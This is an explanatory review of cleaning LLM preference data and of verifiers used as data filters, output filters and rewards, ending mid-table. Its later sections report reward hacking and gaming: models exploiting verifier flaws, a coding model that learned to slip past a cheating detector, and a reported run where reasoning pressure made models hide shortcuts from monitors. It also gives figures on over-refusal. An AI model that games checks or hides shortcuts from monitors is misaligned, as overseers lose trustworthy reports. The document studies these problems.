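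The table gives the average reward. The scale is arbitrary, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| How the method finds doubtful pairs | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | Swap | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest margins | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
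| Lowest margins | Swap | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models | Swap | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority of six | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six | Swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Fewest topic tags | Remove | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Least varied tags | Remove | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
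| Predictability of chosen response | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difference in predictability | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difference in predictability | Swap | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee flagged gave the highest reward on all four datasets. But cleaning lowered the reward in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. For example, removing the pairs that GPT-4o flagged raised the reward on three datasets but lowered it from 6.51 to 5.66 on HelpSteer2.

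The majority filter keeps a pair if at least three of the six reward models approve it, while the unanimous filter discards a pair only if all six reject it. The majority filter is stricter, and it did better on every dataset. Yeh and Li did not test anything stricter, such as requiring five approvals.

They also tried majority removal with seven other training algorithms and four other base models. Across all eight algorithms, it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. In one of the exceptions, which used an algorithm called CPO, the HelpSteer2 reward fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31. Across the five base models, majority removal raised the reward in 15 of 20 cases. All five models improved on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three did on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2, so the dataset seems to matter more than the algorithm.

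### Why removal usually beats swapping

Yeh and Li tested five of the detection methods with both removal and swapping, which gives 20 comparisons. Removal gave a higher reward than swapping in 16 of them, and swapping did worse than no cleaning in 17.

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses can't fix vague prompts like those in many of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs, and it makes correct labels wrong. The imitation stage trains the model to write whichever response is marked as chosen, so after a mistaken swap the model first imitates the worse response and then learns to prefer it.

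To see why the committee did better than GPT-4o, Yeh and Li read 100 Anthropic-HH pairs on which the two disagreed. Most contained two responses of similar quality. When both were harmful, GPT-4o had to pick one and kept the pair about half the time. Yeh and Li argue that such pairs split the committee, which makes removal more likely. Their rule does not imply this, because if six models vote at random, the four votes against a pair needed to remove it occur only 34% of the time. Correlated votes would raise that figure, but not above 50%. The committee may have been more accurate because Yeh and Li chose its members from the top of the RewardBench ranking.

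### How much do these results show?

Yeh and Li also report a win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judged the cleaned-data model's answer at least as good as the full-data model's. Majority removal scored between 65% and 77%. Counting ties inflates these figures, since two equally good models would score above 50%. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, for example, equally good models would score 60%. The win-tie rate was above 50% in 24 of the 30 cases where cleaning lowered the average reward. Each rate is based on 200 prompts, so chance alone could move it by about seven points.

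GPT-4o cleaned the data for two of the methods and judged the results using the same instructions. This could have inflated those methods' scores, but it can't explain the committee's success. The average rewards avoid this problem, and Yeh and Li repeated that measurement with two more reward models. Majority removal came first in 10 of the 12 combinations of evaluator and dataset. In one of the two exceptions, on UltraFeedback, the model trained on uncleaned data scored slightly higher.

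Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. Yeh and Li report no repeated runs, but some of their figures suggest that the variation is large. The reward fell to 5.66 when they removed the lowest-margin tenth of HelpSteer2, but was 6.53 when they removed the lowest fifth, which includes that tenth. Majority removal gained 0.33 on this dataset, less than half the difference between those two runs. The fall from 6.51 to 5.66 after GPT-4o's filtering is also about as large as that difference.

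On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models flagged cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing those same pairs along with others raised it to 8.48. The two additional reward models also scored the model trained without the unanimously flagged pairs below the one trained on uncleaned data, so the evaluator did not cause the drop. Either some runs went badly wrong or the choice of pairs has effects that Yeh and Li do not explain.

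For the methods that remove a fixed share of the data, they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result, which favours those methods. They put the ideal share at 20 to 30% and note that this matches estimates of label noise in Anthropic-HH. Their average rewards don't support that range very well, since the best share was 10% in four of the eight series of tests.

The benchmark had no control that removed the same number of pairs at random, so it can't separate the benefit of cleaner labels from the effect of training on less data. The closest substitutes are the two tag filters, which don't use the labels. On Anthropic-HH they kept fewer than 4% of the prompts but achieved more than half of the committee's gain, and on PKU-SafeRLHF they achieved at least a third of it. Some of the gain may therefore come from better prompts or shorter training. Lin and colleagues found that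 random subsets of Anthropic-HH did no better than the full data, so smaller size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### UltraMix and the cost of a quality filter

A filter that judges each pair correctly can still damage the dataset as a whole if it removes too much of one kind of task. Djuhera and colleagues ran into this problem when they built UltraMix, a new dataset made from the best parts of five open ones. Llama-3.3-70B labelled the task, difficulty and quality of each prompt, and a reward model scored both responses. Their first recipe had four steps:

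1. Keep a pair if the prompt is "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy".
2. Remove it if the reward model prefers the rejected response.
3. Remove the quarter of the remaining pairs in each dataset whose chosen responses score lowest. For programming pairs, keep only the top fifth.
4. Remove duplicates.

This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the strongest of the original datasets. Djuhera and colleagues then added 17,000 pairs about mathematics and programming, and then 3,000 that involved finding information or reasoning. For those 3,000, they accepted prompts of "average" quality if the chosen response had a high score. The table gives the average over 14 benchmarks for two models.

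| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO without reversed pairs | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |
| Five datasets, only prompt-quality filter | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Five datasets, only reversed pairs removed | 51.74 | 57.77 |
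| UltraMix recipe without removing reversed pairs | 52.86 | 58.79 |

The first recipe barely beat TuluDPO on Llama. It raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 56.8 to 61.5, but lowered the scores for following instructions, programming and harder mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues attribute these losses to a change in the mix of tasks. Information-seeking prompts fell from 48.6% of TuluDPO to 28.5% of the filtered data, and reasoning prompts from 19.0% to 5.8%. The final version, with 190,000 pairs, raised these shares to 38.7% and 9.2%. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and cut the training time for Llama from 11 hours to 8. It beat TuluDPO on all eight models they tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

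The explanation is plausible, but the published figures are inconsistent. Raising the information-seeking share from 33.4% of 187,000 pairs to 38.7% of 190,000 would take about 11,000 more information-seeking pairs, but Djuhera and colleagues added only 3,000 pairs in total. The share of mathematics fell after the step that was supposed to add more of it. Elsewhere in the paper, they give TuluDPO's information-seeking share as 38%, which would make the initial loss about half as large. The final mixture scored better than the first one, but the scores don't show that the restored tasks were the reason.

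Comparing UltraMix with the original TuluDPO also overstates the benefit of UltraMix's elaborate recipe. Removing only the reversed pairs from TuluDPO (those where the reward model preferred the rejected response) raised Llama's score to 54.94, which was higher than the first UltraMix's score and achieved nearly half of the final version's gain. The same step improved both models' average scores for each of the five datasets. But when Djuhera and colleagues pooled the five datasets and applied only this step, the result was worse than TuluDPO alone, presumably because the pool contained weaker data and a different balance of tasks. Like PrefCleanBench, the study did not include a random sample of the same size for comparison.

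A developer can easily detect this kind of damage by counting the pairs in each task category before and after filtering. If one category shrinks far more than the others, a separate threshold for each category would preserve the balance better than a single threshold for the whole dataset.

### Could a noise-tolerant loss replace filtering?

Instead of removing mislabelled pairs, a developer can keep all the data and use a training loss that expects some labels to be wrong. There is a theoretical case for being relaxed about random errors. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that if preferred and rejected cases are well separated and the dataset is large, a model can learn to rank new pairs almost perfectly even when many labels have flipped at random. In their theorem, the tolerable noise rate is

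$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the model's internal representations cluster. The second term shrinks as the dataset grows: going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 makes the square root about eight times smaller. With enough clear data, the model can tolerate noise rates close to one half.

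The theorem covers a simplified setting in which the model chooses between two single-token responses. It assumes the errors are random, so more data would not help if they all favoured the same kind of response. Far more samples are also needed when the responses differ only subtly. The case for filtering is therefore strongest when data are scarce, the responses are hard to tell apart, or the errors follow a pattern.

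Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that handles random flips directly. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of labels have flipped, and let $m$ be the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. A response can be marked as chosen for two reasons: it is better and the label is right, or it is worse and the label has flipped. According to the model, the probability of seeing the recorded label is therefore $(1-\eta)\sigma(m) + \eta\,\sigma(-m)$. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives their loss:

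$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

When $a = 0$, this is ordinary DPO. For a noise rate of 20%, $a$ is 0.25. The next table shows how strongly a pair affects training under each loss as the model learns to tell good answers from bad ones.

| Gap between good and bad answers | DPO, correct label | DPO, swapped label | New loss, correct label | New loss, swapped label |
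|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When one label in five is swapped, ordinary DPO stops widening the gap at about 1.4. Under the new loss, the gradient from a swapped pair is always less than four times as large as the gradient from a correct one. Correct pairs are four times as common, so together they outweigh the swapped pairs at any gap. They do so by more if the real noise rate is below 20%, so a developer who doesn't know the rate can safely overestimate it. Earlier noise-tolerant losses lack this property.

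The drawback of this protection is that the loss also gives less weight to correctly labelled pairs that are hard for the model, because it does not separate them from mislabelled pairs. If the model ranks a correctly labelled pair wrongly by a margin of 4, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.98 and the new loss gives it 0.05. A verifier that can consult a patient's notes or a search engine has outside evidence about which label is right.

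The theory also assumes that every pair has a single right answer. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% the other, a loss set for 30% noise treats the minority's preferences as mistakes and keeps widening the margin between the responses, whereas the soft labels described earlier would stop widening it once it matched the 70/30 split. On contested ethical questions, the noise-tolerant loss would therefore suppress minority views even more.

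Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH and on a set of Reddit summaries, flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in addition to any existing noise. They measured win rate as how often GPT-5 rated the trained model's answers above those of the starting model. On Anthropic-HH, DPO's win rate fell from 85% to 70% as they flipped more labels, while the new loss's fell only from 91% to 86%. Averaged over both datasets and all three noise levels, the new loss had a win rate of 86%, against 71% for DPO. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3.1-8B, where they flipped no labels, the new loss had a win rate of 74% and DPO 65%.

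These are large gains over ordinary DPO, but other methods came close. Dr.DPO, an earlier method, averaged 85% in the Llama-3.2-3B tests. IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared one and was not designed for noisy labels, won 87% on the unaltered Reddit data, about the same as the new loss. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding DPO's tendency to overfit. Artificial flips are also the easiest errors for the new loss to handle, because they match its assumptions exactly. Wang, Liu and colleagues' main comparisons do not include filtering.

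PrefCleanBench combines filtering with an older noise-tolerant loss called rDPO. Removing the pairs that the committee flagged raised rDPO's average reward on all four datasets, for example from 4.24 to 5.39 on Anthropic-HH, so the loss had not made filtering redundant. But even with filtering, rDPO scored lower on every dataset than ordinary DPO without filtering. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead found rDPO well ahead of DPO after searching for each method's best settings. rDPO needs an accurate estimate of the noise rate, so the settings could well account for the difference.

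Filtering can also remove faulty pairs that a noise-tolerant loss can't neutralise, such as the burglary pair, because the loss allows only for flipped labels. It makes sense to filter out unsafe, false and meaningless pairs first, then use a noise-tolerant loss to handle any remaining flipped labels. The noise setting should then reflect the filtered data, and the loss will work less well if the errors left after filtering share a pattern.

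### Does contrast matter more than quality?

Many filters require the chosen response to meet an absolute standard. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this is often unnecessary, because a model can learn from the difference between two mediocre responses. They demonstrate this with a simple feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is normally about six for Llama-3.2-3B.

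| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer three headings to three | 6.1 |

Imitation training made the model's answers more like the examples. Preference training on the same answers made it use far more headings than the examples did, until nearly every word was a heading. The model had learned to keep adding headings rather than to aim for three.

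Geng and colleagues then tried this on general ability, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Its developers had built their preference data using responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. This was the same TuluDPO dataset that Djuhera and colleagues filtered. Geng and colleagues instead used responses from two small models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer as rejected. Training on these pairs raised the average score across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3-billion-parameter model itself scored only 57.5.

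Verification did not improve the trained model in this experiment. GPT-4o's verdicts matched 80.5% of the labels based on model size. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the data with those verdicts, reversing most of the others, the average score fell from 63.4 to 62.9. However, they only tested swapping labels, which also did badly in PrefCleanBench, and did not try removing the mismatched pairs.

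Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) make the case for quality in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using the same starting model. They ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model, then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other's rank fixed. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen response from fourth best to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected response varied.

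A second experiment more carefully separated the effect of quality from that of contrast. Improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between the two responses stayed roughly constant, while widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same.

Pan, Cai and colleagues support this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss:

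$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the probabilities that response $y$ appears as the chosen and the rejected response, respectively. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_c$. The trained model then writes answers just like the chosen ones, so its answers are no better than those.

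But developers usually set $\beta$ much lower, often between 0.03 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen ones as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by about 1,000 before rescaling, instead of by 2. This can move the model well beyond the chosen responses, as happened with the headings. The formula therefore fits both sets of results, and the ceiling applies only in a special case.

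The experiments also disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of models of different sizes. Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helped until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Improving the chosen responses helped until they matched the starting model's level, after which the average score hardly improved. Some of the poorer chosen responses in Pan, Cai and colleagues' experiments may have been below that level. Their headline figures also come from AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares whole answers. When the chosen responses improved while the gap stayed wide and constant, the score rose by 8.7 points on this test but by only 3.0 on a test of general knowledge and 0.7 on school mathematics.

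Training on pairs of high-quality responses with little contrast between them can even make a model worse. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from 32-billion or 14-billion-parameter models in the same family, the trained model scored lower than it had before training. Both responses were much better than anything the starting model could write, and training reduced the probability of both. A filter that only checks whether each response is good would keep all of these pairs.

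A filter that sets a high absolute standard for usefulness can discard useful data. Requiring the chosen response to score at least 7 out of 10 would remove many of the weak pairs that worked for Geng and colleagues. So would dropping a pair whenever the target model can write a better answer than the chosen one. Requiring the chosen response to be clearly better than the rejected one would keep those weak pairs, and both research groups' results support removing pairs whose responses barely differ in quality. Reversed pairs also hurt performance in Geng and colleagues' controlled tests. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when it was trained to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's, but fell from 63.9 to 63.2 when the labels were reversed.

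These experiments are poor evidence for relaxing an absolute limit on harm, because their weak responses came from ordinary instruction-trained models and were mediocre rather than dangerous. Preferring a fairly toxic answer to a very toxic one could still teach a model to be less toxic than either, since the model learns from the contrast between them. For pairs that fail only because the chosen answer is dull or incomplete, Pan, Cai and colleagues' results suggest writing a better answer to the same prompt. Doing so would also preserve the mix of tasks, which UltraMix's first filter upset.

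## How does filtering training data differ from filtering a model's outputs?

A developer with a good verifier can use it to filter training data, to check each of the finished model's responses before the user sees it (output filtering), or to supply the reward during reinforcement learning. The same verifier's mistakes have different consequences in each use.

| | Data filter | Output filter | Reward in reinforcement learning |
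|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Existing pairs, before training | Each response, before delivery | Each response the model writes during training |
| False pass | One bad example among many, in the weights until retraining | One bad answer delivered | Training makes that kind of mistake more common |
| False rejection | One sound pair lost | One user refused | The model learns to avoid a kind of good answer |
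| Who can probe it | People who supply data | Every user | The model in training |
| Time to correct it | A new round of training | Until the next response | More training, or a restart |
| After release of the weights | The effect remains | Anyone can leave it out | The effect remains |

Filtering training data changes what the model tends to write but guarantees nothing about any single response. In VERI-DPO's test on 1,000 later patients, GPT-4o found at least one contradicted claim in 58.5% of the original model's summaries and 54.4% of the trained model's.

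An output filter blocks particular responses but doesn't change what the model tends to write. If a model writes burglary advice in one response out of 100, and the filter blocks nine in ten of these, users see such advice once in 1,000 responses. The model still writes it as often as before, and users will see all of it if the filter stops working.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a model gives 10 million responses a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are harmful. If an output filter catches 90% of the harmful responses and blocks 1% of the others, it stops 9,000 harmful responses and 99,900 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless responses for every harmful one.

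The same 1% error rate does little damage in a dataset of 200,000 pairs, a quarter of them faulty. The filter wrongly removes 1,500 of the 150,000 sound pairs, and the model probably learns nearly as much from the rest. The developer can therefore set a stricter threshold for training than for deployment, as long as the removed sound pairs are not concentrated in one kind of task, as they were in UltraMix's first recipe.

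A single false pass has less effect when filtering training data than when filtering outputs, because it is one example among many. But similar false passes add up. If 300 chosen responses repeat the same false claim about a drug, the model may repeat it to everyone who asks, and the developer may struggle to trace the claim back to those pairs.

### Attacks, corrections and released weights

Attackers can rephrase a request thousands of times, see which versions get past an output filter, and share them. People who supply training data normally submit their preference pairs once and never learn which ones the filter kept, which makes the filter harder to evade. This protection is weaker if the developer uses a public verifier, because a contributor can test planted pairs on it before submitting them.

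Output filters are much quicker to correct than data filters. A developer can change the threshold or the written policy, and the change applies to the next response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Alignment Waltz* that separate safety models are more flexible when safety standards change. Correcting a data filter means filtering the data again, retraining the model and testing it. Retraining can be quick for a small model (Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraMix in eight hours), but the faulty model stays in use until its replacement is ready.

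Once a developer releases a model's weights, an output filter protects only the developer's own service, because anyone running the model elsewhere can leave the filter out. The effects of data filtering stay in the weights, although anyone who has the weights can undo them with further training.

### How much computing each one takes

Filtering training data happens once, while filtering outputs continues for as long as the model is in use. Running four verifiers on both responses in 200,000 preference pairs takes 1.6 million checks. Checking each of 10 million daily responses once takes 10 million checks a day, so output filtering passes that total in less than four hours.

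A data filter can use far more time and compute on each check than an output filter, which has to finish while the user waits. The data filter can use large models, web searches and several verifiers per criterion, and it can take two minutes to check a response, as VeriScore does.

The advantage shrinks for a service with few users. At 10,000 responses a day, an output filter needs 160 days to reach 1.6 million checks. It also shrinks if the developer trains new models often and collects new responses from each.

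### Training on verified pairs or picking the best of eight

VERI-DPO compares filtering training data with filtering outputs, using the same verifier for both. To filter outputs, the original model writes eight summaries for each prompt, the verifier labels every claim in them, and the system returns the summary with the highest $n_A - 1.1\,n_B$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of supported and contradicted claims. The model trained on verified pairs writes a single summary, which no verifier checks. Liu, Ni and colleagues also trained a model only to imitate the chosen summaries.

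| Method | Contradicted claims, mining verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, mining verifier | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 11.6% | 15.0 | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| Imitating chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 14.4 | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% | 18.9 | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| Trained on verified pairs | 1.9% | 6.4% | 19.1 | 14.6 | 2,159 |

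The model trained on verified pairs had the lowest rate of contradicted claims according to both judges. It was about level with best-of-eight on supported claims, but best-of-eight's text was 12% shorter. The comparison covers only 20 patients, and the main significance tests compare the trained model with the original, not with best-of-eight.

The selection rule may also have worsened best-of-eight's results. It deducts 1.1 points for a contradicted claim, while the utility score used to build the training pairs deducts 3. A summary with two more supported claims and one more contradicted claim than another would score higher under the selection rule but lower under the utility score. A stricter rule might have narrowed the gap.

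Best-of-eight reduced the rate of contradicted claims by 68% according to the mining verifier but by 28% according to GPT-4o. The trained model's reductions, given earlier, were 82% and 45%. Best-of-eight may lose more of its gain when GPT-4o is the judge because it favours summaries that the verifier misjudges as good, while in training such errors partly cancel out.

Training also took less compute than best-of-eight, except for light use. The team generated and verified 17,280 summaries to build the preference pairs. Best-of-eight writes seven more summaries per prompt than the trained model does, so it has generated more text in total after about 2,500 prompts. This comparison excludes the compute used for DPO training.

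### Why blocking adds refusals

Best-of-eight always delivers a summary, but the usual output filter replaces an unsafe response with a refusal. It can't turn a needless refusal into an answer, so it can only leave over-refusal unchanged or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested each system on three sets of adversarial requests for harmful content and two sets of harmless requests that sound risky, and averaged the results.

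| System | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with output filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Model after reinforcement learning, with output filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two untrained models, one advising the other | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter raised over-refusal by 4.1 percentage points on the original model and by 6.3 on the trained one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that filters do more damage when a model refuses little to begin with. Part of the difference arises because the trained model answers more harmless requests, which leaves more answers for the filter to block. But the filter also blocked a larger share of those answers, 6.9% for the trained model compared with 5.5% for the original.

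Instead of filtering out faulty responses, WaltzRL sends them back for revision. One model responds to the user, and a second model marks the response as unsafe, needlessly refusing or satisfactory. If the response isn't satisfactory, the second model also writes advice, and the first model revises its response once.

Both models are trained with reinforcement learning. The conversation model gets a reward of 1 if its response is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model is rewarded mainly for how much the revision improves that score, and it gets this reward only if it diagnosed the original response correctly.

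When Zhang and colleagues trained only the feedback model, 5.1% of attacks succeeded and the system refused 14.2% of harmless requests. Training both models jointly lowered these figures to 3.7% and 7.6%. It also made interventions rarer. The untrained feedback model triggered revisions on 42.6% of ordinary prompts, compared with 6.7% for the trained one.

The drop in over-refusal may not carry over to other kinds of prompts. It came almost entirely from OR-Bench, where the over-refusal rate fell from 45.3% to 9.9%, and the training prompts included a related set from the same benchmark. On the other test, FORTRESS, the rate fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%. The safety improvement was broader, with the rate of successful attacks on FORTRESS falling from 40.4% to 6.2%.

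### When the verifier supplies the reward

A verifier used as a reward scores new responses throughout training. In the coding experiments in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), the model writes eight new programs for each problem, the verifiers test them, and the results determine the next update to the model's weights.

How the developer combines the verifiers also matters. In one toy task, programs had to replace multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 11 with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". There were 60 checks, one for each number from 1 to 60, and 33 is the only one divisible by both. When the reward was the share of checks passed, the model passed 98.07% of them on average after 153,600 programs, but its chance of handling 33 correctly was 0.03%.

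Yamashita and colleagues instead rank one program above another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. With this rule, the chance of handling 33 correctly was 99.28% at the same point. But the model learns nothing from a group of programs in which none outranks another.

The larger danger is that the model learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Training then maximises

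$$\Pr(\text{accepted}) = \Pr(\text{correct}) + \Pr(\text{wrong but accepted})$$

and the reward is the same for either kind of accepted response. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that always fools the verifier, and each round of training multiplies the odds of using that trick by 1.5. After ten rounds the trick appears in about 5% of responses, and after twenty in 77%. A data filter with the same flaw would admit the trick only as often as it already occurred in the dataset.

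Models do find such tricks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, includes a study in which a judge accepted empty answers. Performance collapsed in five of ten training runs, and 88% of the false passes were empty outputs. Empty answers are probably rare in an ordinary preference dataset, so a data filter with this weakness might never show it. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge model and produced false passes. A style check stopped this behavior.

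A stronger verifier reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two models as verifiers: GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82% of judgements, and GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. The model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the one trained with the stronger verifier had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. In medical tests with the weaker verifier, the rate of undeserved credit started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

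The number of errors a verifier makes does not show how much harm they will do when the verifier is used as a reward. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training often works despite random errors, but errors that the model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two corrections that removed the same number of verifier errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

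Filtering becomes more like reinforcement learning when a developer repeatedly has the target model write new responses, uses a verifier to select among them, and trains the model on the selection. One round gives the model little chance to exploit the verifier, but over many rounds, tricks that fool the verifier can become more common in the model's responses, as they can in reinforcement learning.

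### Why a verifier used in training is a weaker check afterwards

Suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses in every 10,000, and a verifier detects 80 of them. The developer filters the training data with this verifier, and training eliminates 90% of the harmful responses that the verifier would detect but none of the others. The model now gives 28 harmful responses in every 10,000, and the same verifier detects eight of them, so its detection rate has fallen from 80% to 29%.

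If the developer reuses this verifier as an output filter, 20 harmful responses still get through. A different verifier that also catches 80% of harmful responses, but whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would let through about six. Reusing the verifier for monitoring would also make the model look safer than it is, because the number of responses it flags falls by 90% while the number of harmful responses falls by only 72%.

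Reinforcement learning can make this worse by teaching the model to avoid detection. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a coding model that learned to cheat on its tests. The researchers penalised it using a simple detector based on word frequencies. At first, the detector scored a random cheating solution higher than a random honest one 96% of the time. After 240 steps, it did so 14% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. By then the model wrote few comments in its cheating solutions, and comments had presumably given them away before. Another detector, not used in that training, flagged 96% of the cheating solutions.

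Some detectors stay more reliable than others when a model trains against them. When the researchers used the other detector as the penalty, with a high enough weight, cheating fell to 0.0% in the longer training runs. But a developer can't tell from the training verifier's scores whether that verifier is still reliable, which is why *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring the trained model again with verifiers it has never trained against.

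Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related case from reinforcement learning, in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning rather than filtering data. In this small run, which was not part of any production model, terms associated with reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to earn the reward, became 61% less frequent. Yet signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen fewer warnings while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased.

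### Using both filters

Better training and an output filter can work together. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, combining reinforcement learning with Llama Guard 4 cut successful attacks from 26.5% to 5.3%, further than either did alone. Over-refusal still stayed well below the original model's level. The filter stopped 66% of the attacks that succeeded against the original model but only 57% of those that succeeded against the trained one, perhaps because the remaining attacks were harder to recognise. This is indirect evidence for data filtering, since their training used rewards rather than filtered pairs.

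A developer can use the data filter for broad tendencies, such as accuracy and tone, and reserve the output filter for responses that could do serious harm. The better the training works, the more selective the output filter should be. If training halves the number of harmful responses in the earlier example, the same output filter makes about 22 needless refusals, instead of 11, for each harmful response it stops. For less serious faults, the system can have the model revise its response, or choose among several responses, rather than refuse.

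The output filter's mistakes can also improve the next dataset. A harmful response that it missed can become the rejected response in a new pair, and a good answer that it wrongly blocked can become the chosen one. But if developers use the filter's verdicts to select training data, it loses some of its value as an independent check. They should therefore use at least one verifier only for monitoring, not for training or data selection.

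## How does a verifier's bias reach the trained model?

A verifier's random mistakes add noise to the training data, but a bias skews the data in one direction. The bias can change the mix of pairs if the filter removes more good answers of one kind than of another. It can also change the contrast within pairs if the chosen responses that survive differ from the rejected ones in something besides quality. DPO trains the model on that contrast, so it can turn a small bias in the data into a large bias in the model.

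### Changing the mix

Let $P(z)$ be the share of pairs of kind $z$ before filtering, and $a(z)$ the probability that the filter accepts such a pair. The share after filtering is the old share multiplied by the acceptance rate, then rescaled so that the shares add up to 1:

$$P'(z) = \frac{P(z)\,a(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(z')\,a(z')}$$

Suppose 20% of the pairs in a dataset have informal answers, and these are as good as the rest. A verifier accepts 60% of the informal pairs and 90% of the others. Out of 100 pairs, 12 informal ones and 72 others pass, so the informal share falls to 14%. The next table shows the effect of adding verifiers with the same bias, assuming that their decisions on pairs of the same style are independent.

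| Rule | Informal pairs accepted | Other pairs accepted | Informal share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
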